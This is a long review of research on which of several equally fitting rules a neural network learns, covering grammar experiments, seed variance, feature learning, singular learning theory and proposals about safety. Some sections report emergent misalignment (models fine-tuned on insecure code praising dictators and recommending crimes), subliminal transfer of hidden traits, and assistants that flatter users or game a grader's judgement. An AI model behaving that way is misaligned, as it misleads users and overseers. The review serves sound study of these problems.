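To turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into a question, a speaker moves "does" to the front. A model could get this right with a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary, or with a hierarchical rule, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause. English uses the hierarchical rule. The two rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the linear rule gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

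Every question in the training set fitted both rules. A separate test set contained only sentences for which the two rules give different answers, so a model scores 100 per cent on it by always following the hierarchical rule and zero by always following the linear rule. The models had six layers and a vocabulary of 72 words. For each training set, the researchers trained 50 models with different random seeds, which changed the starting weights and the order of the examples.

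The training data also included statements that the model only had to copy. Some were centre-embedded, with a clause interrupting the main one, as in the second unicorn sentence. Others were right-branching, with any extra clause at the end. The model can usually predict the verb in a right-branching sentence from neighbouring words, but in a centre-embedded one it has to connect the verb to a subject further back.

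All the models answered ordinary test questions perfectly. On the questions that separate the rules, the result depended on the copied statements:

| Copied statements | Result on questions that separate the rules |
|---|---|
| All centre-embedded | Strong preference for the hierarchical rule |
| 99% centre-embedded, 1% right-branching | Hierarchical rule much less likely |
| 1% centre-embedded, 99% right-branching | Linear rule in all runs |
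| All right-branching | About 25% correct, close to chance, so neither rule |

Copying a statement gives a model no information about which verb to move in a question, so the rule the models learned for forming questions came from data for a different task. Results were similar for a second task, changing verbs from past to present tense. Most models did worse than chance on right-branching test sentences when only 5 per cent of the training sentences were centre-embedded, but most succeeded when half were.

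The variety of sentence structures also mattered. Qin and colleagues counted the distinct structures among centre-embedded statements. With fewer than five, the models applied the hierarchical rule to structures they had seen and guessed on very different ones. Between about five and 20, training was unstable. With 50 or more, the models reliably applied the rule to both. When the data favoured the linear rule, greater variety led the models to apply that rule consistently. Variety therefore seems to affect whether a model adopts a general rule, and the share of centre-embedded sentences affects which one.

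### Runs that differ only in their random seed

The random seed had little effect on training loss or accuracy on ordinary questions, but a large effect on which rule the network learned. When 10 per cent of the copied statements were right-branching, the runs that stabilised finished near either 0 or 100 per cent accuracy on the separating questions. The other runs never stabilised, and their accuracy varied widely between checkpoints. On the original dataset, every run followed the linear rule when its training loss levelled off, and many moved towards the hierarchical rule only later, a delay that resembles grokking. A developer who tested one model at one checkpoint could easily misjudge which rule another run of the same training recipe would learn.

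*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) repeated the question task with 80 seeds for each setting and twice as many training steps. When 90 per cent of the copied statements were centre-embedded, three-layer models clustered around 70 per cent on the separating questions, and few reached 100. Most six-layer models scored 100 per cent, but some scored zero. The larger models applied a rule more consistently, but the rule they learned varied more from seed to seed. Some runs still learned the linear rule when all the copied statements were centre-embedded.

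More broadly, Zhao and colleagues wanted to explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. They trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 runs at each model size, each using a different random seed. At many sizes, the scores formed a high cluster and a low one. As the models grew, the most common score jumped from low to high, but the share of runs that scored above 20 per cent mostly rose gradually. The exception was the step from two to three layers, where highly successful runs first appeared.

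Gradual change can look sudden when a researcher trains only one model of each size. Suppose each run either masters a task or fails completely, and the chance of success is 40 per cent at one size and 60 per cent at the next. The researcher then has a 36 per cent chance of seeing a jump from failure to success and a 16 per cent chance of seeing the reverse. In a counting task with 250 seeds per size, average accuracy fell over a range of widths because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful runs kept improving.

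The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure based on the model's loss. All-or-nothing scoring, which Schaeffer and co-authors blamed for many such jumps, therefore can't fully explain these results.

### Abrupt changes inside a smooth loss curve

Averaging over seeds can hide differences between runs, and averaging over examples can hide changes within a single run. If a model learns 100 skills abruptly but at different times, its total loss may fall smoothly. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method called POLCA to find such changes. It divides the change in loss on each example *x* among many directions *b* in weight space. Apart from a correction for curvature, the share of one direction is

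(*b* · ∇*L*(*x*; *θ*)) (*b* · Δ*θ*)

where Δ*θ* is the change in the weights between two checkpoints. The directions are those in which the loss curves most sharply at successive points in training. POLCA adds up each direction's shares over time and groups examples whose curves have similar shapes.

The researchers tested this on a 9-million-parameter transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of an answer require a carry from the column to the right. When the researchers grouped digits by ordinary loss curves, the groups reflected the digits' positions. But carries made up at most 51 per cent of any of these groups, compared with 97 per cent of the best POLCA group. About 36 per cent of POLCA's groups also showed an abrupt change after the overall loss had levelled off, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss did.

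The 97 per cent figure is the best result from 50 directions. Fifty random directions produced a group with 90 per cent carries, so much of the improvement comes from searching many directions. The choice of directions mattered more for finding late changes, which appeared in only 3 per cent of groups when the directions were random.

On a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, POLCA found groups that corresponded to points of grammar. In one case, the loss on noun phrases that rename the noun before them moved in the opposite direction from the loss on similar-looking items in lists. The researchers chose the final labels by hand after looking at the examples. They have used the method only on small models because it needs frequent checkpoints and curvature calculations that take a lot of compute.

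POLCA could help researchers identify when a model adopts a rule, but Kangaslahti and colleagues did not study competing rules. When two rules give the same answer to every training question, learning either one lowers the loss on the same questions. So researchers would still need examples on which the rules disagree to tell which one the model had learned.

### Same or different?

Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, varied the strength of feature learning instead of the mix of data. They trained a network to decide whether two symbols, each a list of *d* numbers, were the same, and used only *L* different symbols in training. The network could fit the training pairs by relying on details of those symbols or by learning to compare any two symbols. They tested it on new symbols to measure how well it had learned to compare.

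A network with four hidden neurons can judge whether two symbols are the same. Each neuron has one set of weights for each symbol. In two neurons the sets are equal, and their activity favours the answer "same", while in the other two the sets are opposite, and their activity favours "different". When the symbols match, the opposite weights cancel, so only the "same" neurons contribute. When the symbols differ, all four neurons may contribute, so the "different" neurons need to be weighted more heavily. If they are weighted *ρ* times as heavily, the network correctly identifies a share (2/π) arctan *ρ* of differing pairs, which is half at *ρ* = 1 and 94 per cent at *ρ* = 10.

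In simulations, rich networks developed weights of this kind and lazy ones did not. Tong and Pehlevan estimate a rich network's accuracy on new symbols as

½ + ½ Φ(√(2(*L*² − *L*)/(13(π − 2))))

for three or more training symbols, where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below *z*. This gives 91 per cent with three symbols and 97 per cent with five, whatever the length *d* of the lists. For lazy networks, they prove that a number of symbols proportional to *d*² is enough, so doubling *d* could quadruple the symbols needed. The rich estimate relies on a heuristic argument, but it matched the simulations closely.

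Image tests mostly gave the same result. Richer networks needed fewer training examples to tell whether two patterns of dots matched, or whether two shapes were rotated versions of each other. They also did better with larger images. But the richest network did worst on photographs from classes the networks had never seen, possibly because it overfitted a small training set.

When the researchers added a lot of noise to the symbols, even lazy networks tended to do better than an ideal memorizer, so they were not simply memorizing. The experiment therefore supports the view that rich and lazy networks differ in degree, with rich networks depending less on surface detail. It doesn't show which of two equally abstract rules a rich network would learn, such as "agree with the user" or "tell the truth".

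### Solutions other than the simplest

Different seeds don't always lead to different solutions. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, trained networks whose activity at each moment feeds into the next on three tasks from neuroscience: adding up one of two noisy signals, remembering the latest direction of three switches, and holding an angle in memory. For each task, they trained 40 networks, using ten seeds for each of four sizes of initial weights. All the networks found essentially the same simple solution, which stores information as a stable pattern of activity.

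To find others, the researchers trained a new network with a penalty:

total loss = task loss + *λ* × similarity to the earlier network

The similarity is the share of the earlier network's activity that a linear formula can predict from the new network's activity. This measure excludes the activity that directly produces the output, because any two networks that solve the same task must share it. A third network then had to differ from both earlier ones.

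The alternative networks stored information in oscillating activity. They usually performed worse than the standard ones under training conditions, but sometimes better under conditions that were rare or absent in training. One alternative for the angle task did much better when the noise was high and the memory period long, and much worse when the memory period was short. Similar performance in training had hidden this difference. The penalty can show that another solution exists, but not how often ordinary training would find it.

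Qian and Pehlevan presented this work at ICLR in 2026. Other researchers at the institute report more natural variety. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) describe thousands of recurrent networks that performed equally well but could differ dramatically inside. How much solutions vary probably depends on the task and on how researchers measure similarity, so agreement on three simple memory tasks is weak evidence that solutions will agree elsewhere.

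### Evidence from larger language models

The mix of data, the strength of feature learning and chance can each change which solution a small network adopts. None of these studies varied all three together, so they don't show which matters most. It is also uncertain whether the findings hold for large language models, and Qin and colleagues warn that theirs may not.

The closest test in this group of studies comes from Zhao and colleagues, who used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Training such models from scratch dozens of times would be expensive, so they reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random weights and continued training. The new data mixed news text with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects.

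When MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored near zero. At 10 per cent, they split into one group near zero and another at or above 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. When the share of MMLU questions exceeded 20 per cent, all of them scored around 25 per cent or higher. The larger model consistently scored in that range with the 10 per cent mixture. The smaller models' loss on MMLU also formed separate clusters at 10 per cent, while their loss on the general training data did not.

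The experiment reproduces the split between seeds in a real language model, but not the choice between two rules. The models in the low group had failed to learn the answer format, whereas the grammar models had learned different ways to answer. All the runs shared their pretraining, so the experiment can't show how much results would differ between complete pretraining runs.

Earlier work on BERT, an older and smaller language model, bears more directly on which rule a network learns. R. Thomas McCoy and co-authors found that BERT models with similar test scores could generalize very differently. Aaron Mueller and Tal Linzen found that pretraining on large amounts of natural language helped transformers learn the hierarchical rule, which suggests that the effect of data extends beyond artificial sentences. Neither result shows how often today's largest models would learn different rules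 if developers retrained them.

### Inputs unlike the training data

The grammar experiments measure how a network chooses between two rules on inputs where the rules give different answers, which most of the solvable models leave out. They show that the choice can be systematic, that data from a neighbouring task can influence it, and that ordinary test scores may not reveal it. They don't provide a formula for predicting the choice from the data, and because results vary with the random seed, any such prediction could only be a probability. For the assistant, this suggests that training material with no questions from mistaken users could still push it towards honesty or flattery, and that two assistants trained on identical data could turn out differently. If one run in ten produced a flattering assistant, a developer would need 29 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

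## Whether solvable models can predict how learned dispositions generalize

In the grammar experiments, researchers had to train the networks to find out which of two rules they would learn. A theory that predicted this would use something measurable before training to calculate the network's output on an input where the rules disagree. As an illustration, the calculation below extends the first section's two-number example from lazy to rich training. It does not describe a real assistant.

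### Two cues that always agree in training

Suppose an assistant judges claims from two cues. The cue *x*₁ is 1 if the evidence supports the claim and −1 if it doesn't, and *x*₂ records in the same way whether the user believes it. In training the user is always right, so the cues match, and the right output is their common value. The network receives the first cue at double size:

*f*(*x*) = 2*β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂

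If gradient descent adjusts *β*₁ and *β*₂ directly, starting from zero, training is lazy and the model is the earlier example with *c*₁ = 2 and *c*₂ = 1. The cues have kernel strengths 4 and 1 and influence the output in that ratio, so the trained network computes 0.8*x*₁ + 0.2*x*₂. When the evidence supports a claim that the user rejects, *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = −1, so the output is 0.6.

A diagonal linear network replaces each weight with a difference of two squares, *β*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ² − *v*ᵢ². All the *u*s and *v*s start at the same value, *α*, so the output again starts at zero and the kernel strengths are again in the ratio 4 to 1. But each *u* now grows at a rate proportional to its own size, so a cue that gains influence also learns faster. Solving the equations for continuous training gives

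*β*₁ = 2*α*² sinh(2*ρ*) and *β*₂ = 2*α*² sinh(*ρ*)

where *ρ* starts at zero and adds up the corrections made so far. The first cue's influence on the output, divided by the second's, is therefore

2 sinh(2*ρ*)/sinh(*ρ*) = 4 cosh(*ρ*)

A network with a large *α* fits the data while *ρ* is still small, so the ratio stays near 4, as in lazy training. With a tiny *α*, *ρ* must grow large before the network fits the data, and the first cue ends up with almost all the influence.

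| Starting size of the weights, *α* | Output when the cues are 1 and −1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Approaching 0 | 1.00 |

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, solved this kind of network for any number of inputs. Among all the weights that fit the data, training selects those with the smallest sum of squares when *α* is large, and those with the smallest sum of absolute values when *α* is near zero. In the example, minimizing the sum of absolute values gives *β*₁ = 0.5 and *β*₂ = 0, because *β*₁ contributes twice as much to the fit per unit of weight. Their formula also covers every *α* in between.

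The starting kernel isn't always enough to predict the output. Suppose the network received both cues at the same size but started with the first cue's weights twice as large as the second's. The kernel strengths would again be 4 and 1, but the output would be 0.6 at every *α*. A forecast for rich training therefore has to consider whether the strengths come from the cues' sizes or from the starting weights.

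### What the calculation needs from a real model

The calculation is a good argument for this kind of theory because it predicts which rule wins, and by how much, without using any examples on which the rules conflict. It also predicts something a developer might not guess. If the user's opinion were the stronger cue, lazy training would produce an assistant that mostly flatters, with an output of −0.6, and rich training would produce one that always flatters. The theory of fine-tuning adds a way for pretraining to set the strengths of the cues.

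However, nobody appears to have measured the equivalent features and their strengths in a language model, where the two features would be being honest and merely seeming honest. A researcher would first have to find them, and they probably overlap heavily because most honest answers also look honest. Simon and colleagues concede that a mathematical theory of training will be too low-level to answer important questions of meaning on its own. They look to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the features and mechanisms inside trained networks, for help, but they list the formal definition of a feature among the field's open problems.

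A theory of average loss can also miss the behaviour that matters. Suppose the user is wrong in one training example in 1,000. The lazy network quickly reaches about 0.8*x*₁ + 0.2*x*₂, which leaves an error of 0.4 on those examples. This adds only 0.00016 to the average squared error, so a developer watching the loss would think that training had finished. Correcting the error takes about 1,600 times as long as learning from the examples where the cues agree, because the corresponding eigenvalue is so small.

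### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and co-authors reported in 2025 that a language model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked unrelated questions. This spread of bad behaviour from narrow training is called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and co-authors presented the same code as material for a security course.

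Both "write insecure code" and "behave badly in general" are rules that fit the insecure-code data. Anna Soligo and co-authors found that fine-tuning moves a model more easily towards the general rule than the narrow one (described in Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, 2026). In terms of the two cues, general bad behaviour would be the stronger one, but calling it stronger only restates the finding unless someone measures cue strength before training.

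Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, came close to doing so. They took 822 prompts from chatbot conversations that a model could plausibly answer harmfully. Before fine-tuning, they recorded each model's internal activity on every prompt and measured its distance from the average activity on the fine-tuning prompts. After fine-tuning, a language model rated the answers for "evilness" from 0 to 100. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and rating averaged −0.73, so prompts closer to the fine-tuning data tended to get answers rated more evil. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07.

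The kernel formula for lazy fine-tuning gives a reason to expect this. If the kernel is the dot product of the model's activity on two prompts, and all the examples have similar errors, fine-tuning changes the output on a prompt in proportion to the dot product of the model's activity on that prompt with its average activity on the fine-tuning prompts. Li and colleagues used a distance based on a normalized version of that dot product.

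The correlation overstates how well one could predict a single answer. Li and colleagues averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the scatter, and reported the result from the layer that worked best. For three of their four datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer.

Their other results are evidence against a single, ready-made "evil" feature. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing its content reduced misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average. In one model, the directions of internal activity associated with misalignment were similar after training on bad medical and bad financial advice (a cosine of 0.77) but unrelated after training on bad medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). Askin and colleagues also found that misalignment spread more strongly to prompts that shared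 a task with the fine-tuning data, such as tutoring or summarizing, than to prompts on the same subject. They reproduced this in a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, where every task has two valid answers and one of them is arbitrarily labelled misaligned. A solvable theory might be able to describe a system that simple, but they studied it by experiment.

Nadaf tested a forecast that is closer still to kernel theory. For 75 groups of prompts, Nadaf used gradients at the starting weights to calculate how far the first optimizer step would shift the model towards a misaligned answer and away from an aligned one. The forecasts correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the shifts that training produced, for up to 375 steps. Much of this correlation arises because answers to some prompts move more easily than others under any training. Harmless chat data had a slightly larger first-step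 effect than insecure code. The forecast shift also didn't translate into the expected behaviour. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for the security-course version.

The same study found a group of directions in the model's activity before fine-tuning that separates reckless from cautious speakers in four subjects. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. This suggests that pretraining had already created the features underlying the broad misalignment. However, the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, and the evidence comes from one 14-billion-parameter model. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and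 colleagues, 2026) also found evidence for the role of such features in four models, where strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent. But fine-tuning on human-written documents related to those features did not reliably cause misalignment, while fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers with the same content did.

The broad solution may also be the only one that ordinary training finds. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tried different learning schedules to find models that fitted the narrow data equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong examples. It also reports that a model's activity on a test prompt before fine-tuning could predict detailed alignment scores afterwards.

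A theory would also have to explain why misalignment sometimes doesn't spread. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. Larger models were more susceptible. The misalignment appeared only after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so stopping training early often prevented it. With a fixed kernel, the broad behaviour should start to spread from the first step. Late onset therefore suggests either that the features change or that a gradual shift becomes visible only after it passes some threshold. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) attributes the almost immediate recovery of misaligned models given a few good examples largely to differences in response length.

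Tests can also miss the behaviour. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites experiments by Dubiński and co-authors in which, after the bad data was diluted or harmless fine-tuning was added, misalignment no longer showed up in general tests but persisted on prompts that resembled the training context. An accurate forecast of average behaviour would not have revealed it either.

No solvable model appears to have predicted emergent misalignment before Betley and co-authors found it. The kernel account fits some of the later measurements, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still calls the reason for the broad spread contested.

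### Subliminal learning

In emergent misalignment, the training data contain bad behaviour. Alex Cloud and co-authors showed in 2025 that a trait can also pass between models through data with no visible connection to it, an effect they named subliminal learning. In their experiment, a teacher model that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Both models started from the same weights.

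In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a preference for cats. The original model named the cat as its favourite animal in 3.1 per cent of answers. The figure was 2.9 per cent after training on numbers from an unbiased teacher and 91.1 per cent after training on numbers from the teacher with the cat preference.

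Cloud and co-authors published a theorem with their experiments, and a simplified version needs only two gradients. Let *a* be the gradient of the trait with respect to the weights at the shared starting point, and *b* the gradient of some unrelated output, such as the next number in a sequence. The teacher takes a small step along *a*, which strengthens the trait and also shifts the unrelated output by *a* · *b*. A student that imitates this shift moves along *b* by an amount proportional to *a* · *b*. That changes the student's own trait by

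(*a* · *b*)(*a* · *b*) = (*a* · *b*)²

which is never negative, so the student can't move away from the trait. If the student starts from other weights, its gradients are *a*′ and *b*′, and the change is (*a* · *b*)(*a*′ · *b*′), which can have either sign.

This is a lazy-regime calculation with a kernel that links two different outputs of the same network. It explains a surprising change in behaviour on inputs unlike the training data, which most solvable models do not. But *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the guarantee holds only for the student's first training step, and only if the teacher's change shows up in the output that the student imitates. After many steps, the student may match that output in ways unrelated to the trait.

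Li and colleagues extended the kernel calculation to many steps and tested it on handwritten digits. They trained a teacher network to classify digits, then trained a student on random noise to reproduce extra outputs of the teacher that had nothing to do with the digit classes. The student classified 75 per cent of digits correctly when it shared the teacher's starting weights, but only 9.5 per cent, about chance, when it didn't. The theory explains that noise works better than real images because it excites more of the network's features. The multi-step argument assumes that interference from other training examples averages out, and its extension to language models is mostly an analogy. The main facts the theory explains were already known.

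Later papers disagree about whether the teacher and student must share starting weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must, because the teacher acts like a random network that only an identical student can decode. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found statistically significant transfer between models with different starting weights, training data and even sizes. The theorem guarantees a first step in the right direction when starting weights are shared, but it doesn't explain how transfer can happen without them.

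Researchers also disagree about what passes from teacher to student. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the effect to one direction in the model's internal activity, and removing this direction from the teacher eliminated nearly all of the effect. One direction may be enough to pass on a favourite animal but not a more complex trait. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the best single direction raised accuracy at counting letters from 27.3 to 48.8 per cent, while subliminal learning raised it to 59.8 per cent.

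*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) gives the best example of a theoretical prediction made before the experiment that tested it. The teacher's trait is a known direction, and the paper treats the student's task as recovering that direction from noisy evidence. The theory predicts that fresh data will reduce the student's error but that further training on the same data can't average it away. An experiment with a single training step confirmed this, and a correction suggested by the theory brought the recovered direction much closer to the true one. Because the prediction is about how much data a known trait needs, a developer can't use it to find out which unknown traits a student will pick up.

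The Kempner groups do not seem to have published a solvable model of either finding, although their kernel methods are similar to those other researchers have used.

### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, instead analyzes the choice between solutions by how many settings of the weights implement each one. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) starts from the difficulty illustrated by the example of the honest assistant and the flatterer.

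The theory assigns each region of weight space a free energy, and an ideal Bayesian learner favours the region where it is lowest. For *n* training examples, its leading terms are

*nL* + *λ* log *n*

where *L* is the lowest training loss in the region and *λ*, the learning coefficient, measures how complex the solution is. To find *λ*, count the weights whose loss is within *ε* of the minimum. Their volume shrinks as *ε*^*λ*, so a solution with a small *λ* leaves more room for error. For one weight with loss *w*², *λ* is 1/2. For the flatter loss *w*⁴ it is 1/4, and at *ε* = 0.0001 ten times as many weights qualify.

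Because the two terms grow at different rates, the learner can switch solutions as data accumulate. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.001 higher than another but a learning coefficient lower by 10. The learner favors the simpler solution until it has about 117,000 examples, then jumps to the more accurate one. If two rules fit the data equally well, the loss terms cancel and the rule with the lower *λ* is more probable. With 10,000 examples, a difference of 0.5 in *λ* makes it about 100 times as probable. So in principle, the theory can also predict which rule a model will learn.

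It makes no such prediction for the diagonal network with two cues. The weights that fit the data form a smooth surface, and everywhere on that surface the loss rises as the square of the distance from it. The learning coefficient is therefore 1/2 whether the network follows the evidence, the user or any mix of the two. The starting weights and the path of gradient descent determine which of these training produces, and the leading terms of the Bayesian theory include neither. Hoogland acknowledges this gap. The programme replaces gradient descent with an idealized Bayesian learner, then tests whether its predictions hold in networks trained the usual way.

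The programme's most firmly established results are in the mathematics of Bayesian learning. In 2024 Hoogland and co-authors also used estimates of the learning coefficient to identify distinct stages in the training of small transformers. Detecting stages helps researchers find out when a model changes, but it doesn't establish what the model will do on new inputs. Simon and colleagues think the programme shares their goal and that the two groups could exchange tools.

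Flatness could explain emergent misalignment if the loss hardly changed as training moved the model along the directions that separate reckless from cautious speakers. Nadaf looked for such flatness in a related set of directions in weight space and found none. The loss rose with the square of the distance, as at an ordinary minimum, and the total curvature was about seven times that along random directions. This rules out only the simplest version of the idea, because Nadaf didn't measure the learning coefficient or compare the broad solution with the narrow one.

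### An experiment that would decide the matter

Researchers already have most of the tools for a direct test. *Knowingly Wrong* describes an earlier proposal to screen fine-tuning data by measuring how strongly they point along persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activity associated with traits such as evil. The forecasts from activation distance and from the first gradient step go further. A decisive test would add two rules that fit the training data equally well, and a numerical forecast recorded before training:

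1. Make a dozen versions of one open language model by giving each some extra pretraining. In some versions this should strengthen the features for truth, and in others those for the user's opinion.
2. Write 2,000 fine-tuning questions on which the user's stated opinion is right, and 500 test questions on which it is wrong.
3. Before fine-tuning, compute the kernel between every test question and every training question, a million pairs for each version. Use it to forecast how strongly the fine-tuned model will favour correcting the user on each test question, and publish the forecasts.
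4. Fine-tune every version with at least ten random seeds and several learning rates, then compare the results with the forecasts.

The kernel forecast adds something useful only if it beats two simpler forecasts. One assumes that fine-tuning changes nothing, and the other uses only the distance between the test question and the training data. If the kernel forecast succeeds at low learning rates and fails at high ones, the lazy theory is right where it is meant to apply, but developers also need a theory of how the features change. With 500 questions, sampling error in one run's rate of flattery is only about 4 percentage points either way. If runs with different seeds vary by much more than that, even a good theory could give only probabilities.

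The forecasts should cover individual questions as well as the average. Before training, researchers could use the theory to pick the ten questions on which the assistant is most likely to flatter. This would test whether the theory can predict rare failures.

A harder version would replace the user's opinion with a human grader's judgement. The grader would be predictably wrong about the test answers but right about every training answer, so "be honest" and "seem honest to the grader" would fit the training data equally well. Researchers would then have to measure the strengths of those two features before training, because the two-cue calculation treats them as known.

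## Safety relevance as claimed and as shown

Nobody has run the test described in the previous section, so the case for the theory's value to safety rests on less direct evidence. Some researchers give safety as a motive for the work, and some argue for a specific way it could help. A few results already bear on safety, though most come from outside the theory groups.

### Safety as a motive

*Scaling Neural Networks*, the abstract of a talk at the Fields Institute, a mathematics centre in Toronto, has the plainest statement of safety relevance. The speaker, apparently Pehlevan, wants a first-principles understanding of large networks to ensure their safety, reliability and efficiency. The abstract then lists the theory's results on scaling laws, hyperparameter transfer and in-context learning. Hyperparameter transfer helps with efficiency, and predictable training arguably helps with reliability,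 but none of the results measures safety, which appears only as a motive.

Simon and colleagues make a larger claim in their paper on learning mechanics, published in April 2026. Their practical goals for the theory are to greatly reduce hyperparameter tuning, provide tools that help to design datasets, and give AI safety work rigorous foundations. Two Harvard theorists, Bordelon and Atanasov, are among the paper's 14 authors and so have endorsed these goals. Most of the others work elsewhere, and the paper doesn't commit the institute to the goals.

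Imbue, the AI company that funds Simon's research, published an interview with him and his co-author Daniel Kunin to accompany the paper. Kunin, a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley, said that a theory would make the field more efficient and "potentially more safe", because researchers could think about the risks and design ways to reduce them. Imbue, however, says it funds the work because it expects theory to make AI systems easier to build openly and harder to monopolize. That goal concerns who controls AI, and it could conflict with safety if openly available models are easier to misuse.

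On other occasions the same researchers don't mention safety. The Pehlevan Group's *Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation* announces a joint project to understand and improve how large networks "learn, compute, scale, reason, and imagine". Lang, writing for the institute about Kakade's plenary talk, lists only benefits for pretraining, such as training without a fixed end date. The omission suggests that their work isn't organized around safety, but it doesn't show that they are indifferent to it, since these are short texts for particular audiences.

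### Routes from theory to safety

Kunin's comparison with bridge building is a good reason to expect a theory of training to matter for safety. An engineer designs a bridge directly and can calculate when it might fall. A developer chooses the data, the architecture and the training settings, and gradient descent produces the model, so it is hard to tell from those choices how the model will fail. A theory that connected those choices to failures would help, but it would need an agreed definition of failure, as engineers have for bridges. The Harvard groups mostly predict loss, and an assistant that flatters its users can still have a very low loss.

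Simon and colleagues also argue that theory could help with regulation. They think some regulation of AI will probably be necessary, and that it is difficult to regulate a technology nobody can describe clearly. A theory that identified the variables that matter in a large model could support oversight and control. The argument is incomplete, because they don't name a variable that a regulator should measure. Regulators can also do much without a theory, such as requiring developers to report how often a model helps with dangerous requests. Theory would help most when someone has to extrapolate from a test, for example from one training run to the next.

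Simon and colleagues develop one route, support for mechanistic interpretability, in more detail. If interpretability researchers could reliably find a model's features, they could check whether an assistant was following the evidence or the user's opinion. Simon and colleagues say the field depends on four assumptions that a theory of training could make precise, test and perhaps derive. The last column of the table adds what could go wrong if a developer tried to find and remove the feature for the user's opinion.

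| Assumption | Meaning | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Linear representability | A feature corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activity | Removing one direction leaves part of the feature behind |
| Locality | A feature or circuit sits in particular parts of the model | The developer edits one part and misses copies elsewhere |
| Sparsity | Each feature matters on only a small fraction of inputs | Removing the feature changes many unrelated answers |
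| Compositionality | Complex computations are built from simpler, separate ones | Understanding the parts doesn't reveal what the whole will do |

Kempner researchers have already shown that assumptions of this kind matter. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. According to the Kempner Institute, a study by Thomas Fel, Demba Ba and co-authors found that each autoencoder design captures only the concepts whose geometry fits its built-in assumptions and misses others, including nonlinear ones. Isabel Papadimitriou and co-authors used sparse autoencoders on models that handle both images and text, and found that common concepts stayed stable from run to run while rare ones varied. A safety researcher looking for a rare but dangerous feature might therefore find it in one run and miss it in the next.

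These are demonstrated results about a tool that safety researchers use, but they came from interpretability research and didn't need the training equations described in earlier sections. Simon and colleagues hope that theory will also explain why particular features form, much as evolution explains why animals have the organs they do. In their clearest examples of finished work, the interpretability findings came before the theory. For instance, interpretability researchers found that small networks use wave-like features to do modular arithmetic, and theorists, including Morwani, then set out to explain it.

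Kernel theory has a more direct use in data attribution, which traces a model's output back to the training examples responsible for it. Simon and colleagues count attribution methods based on the neural tangent kernel among the theory's existing practical successes. If a model's output starts at zero and training is lazy, the trained model's output is the same kind of weighted sum of kernel values as in lazy fine-tuning. Each term is one training example's contribution, so a developer could look for the examples that contributed most to a flattering answer.

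However, an example's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. Suppose two identical training examples taught the model to answer 1 on some input. Each contributes 0.5. If the developer deletes one and retrains, the other contributes the full 1 and the answer doesn't change. Large text collections contain many near-duplicates, so a developer might have to find and remove a whole group of examples before the flattery stopped. The attribution methods exist, but their use against a bad disposition has so far been argued for rather than demonstrated.

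Simon and colleagues also respond to the objection that human theory is pointless because AI systems will understand themselves before people do. They expect human experts to remain involved. They add that safety requires some human oversight, unless one trusts AI systems to police themselves, and that a theory people can follow gives them "a foot in the door". This is a sensible argument for human understanding in general, but a weaker one for this theory, which mostly predicts loss, not honesty.

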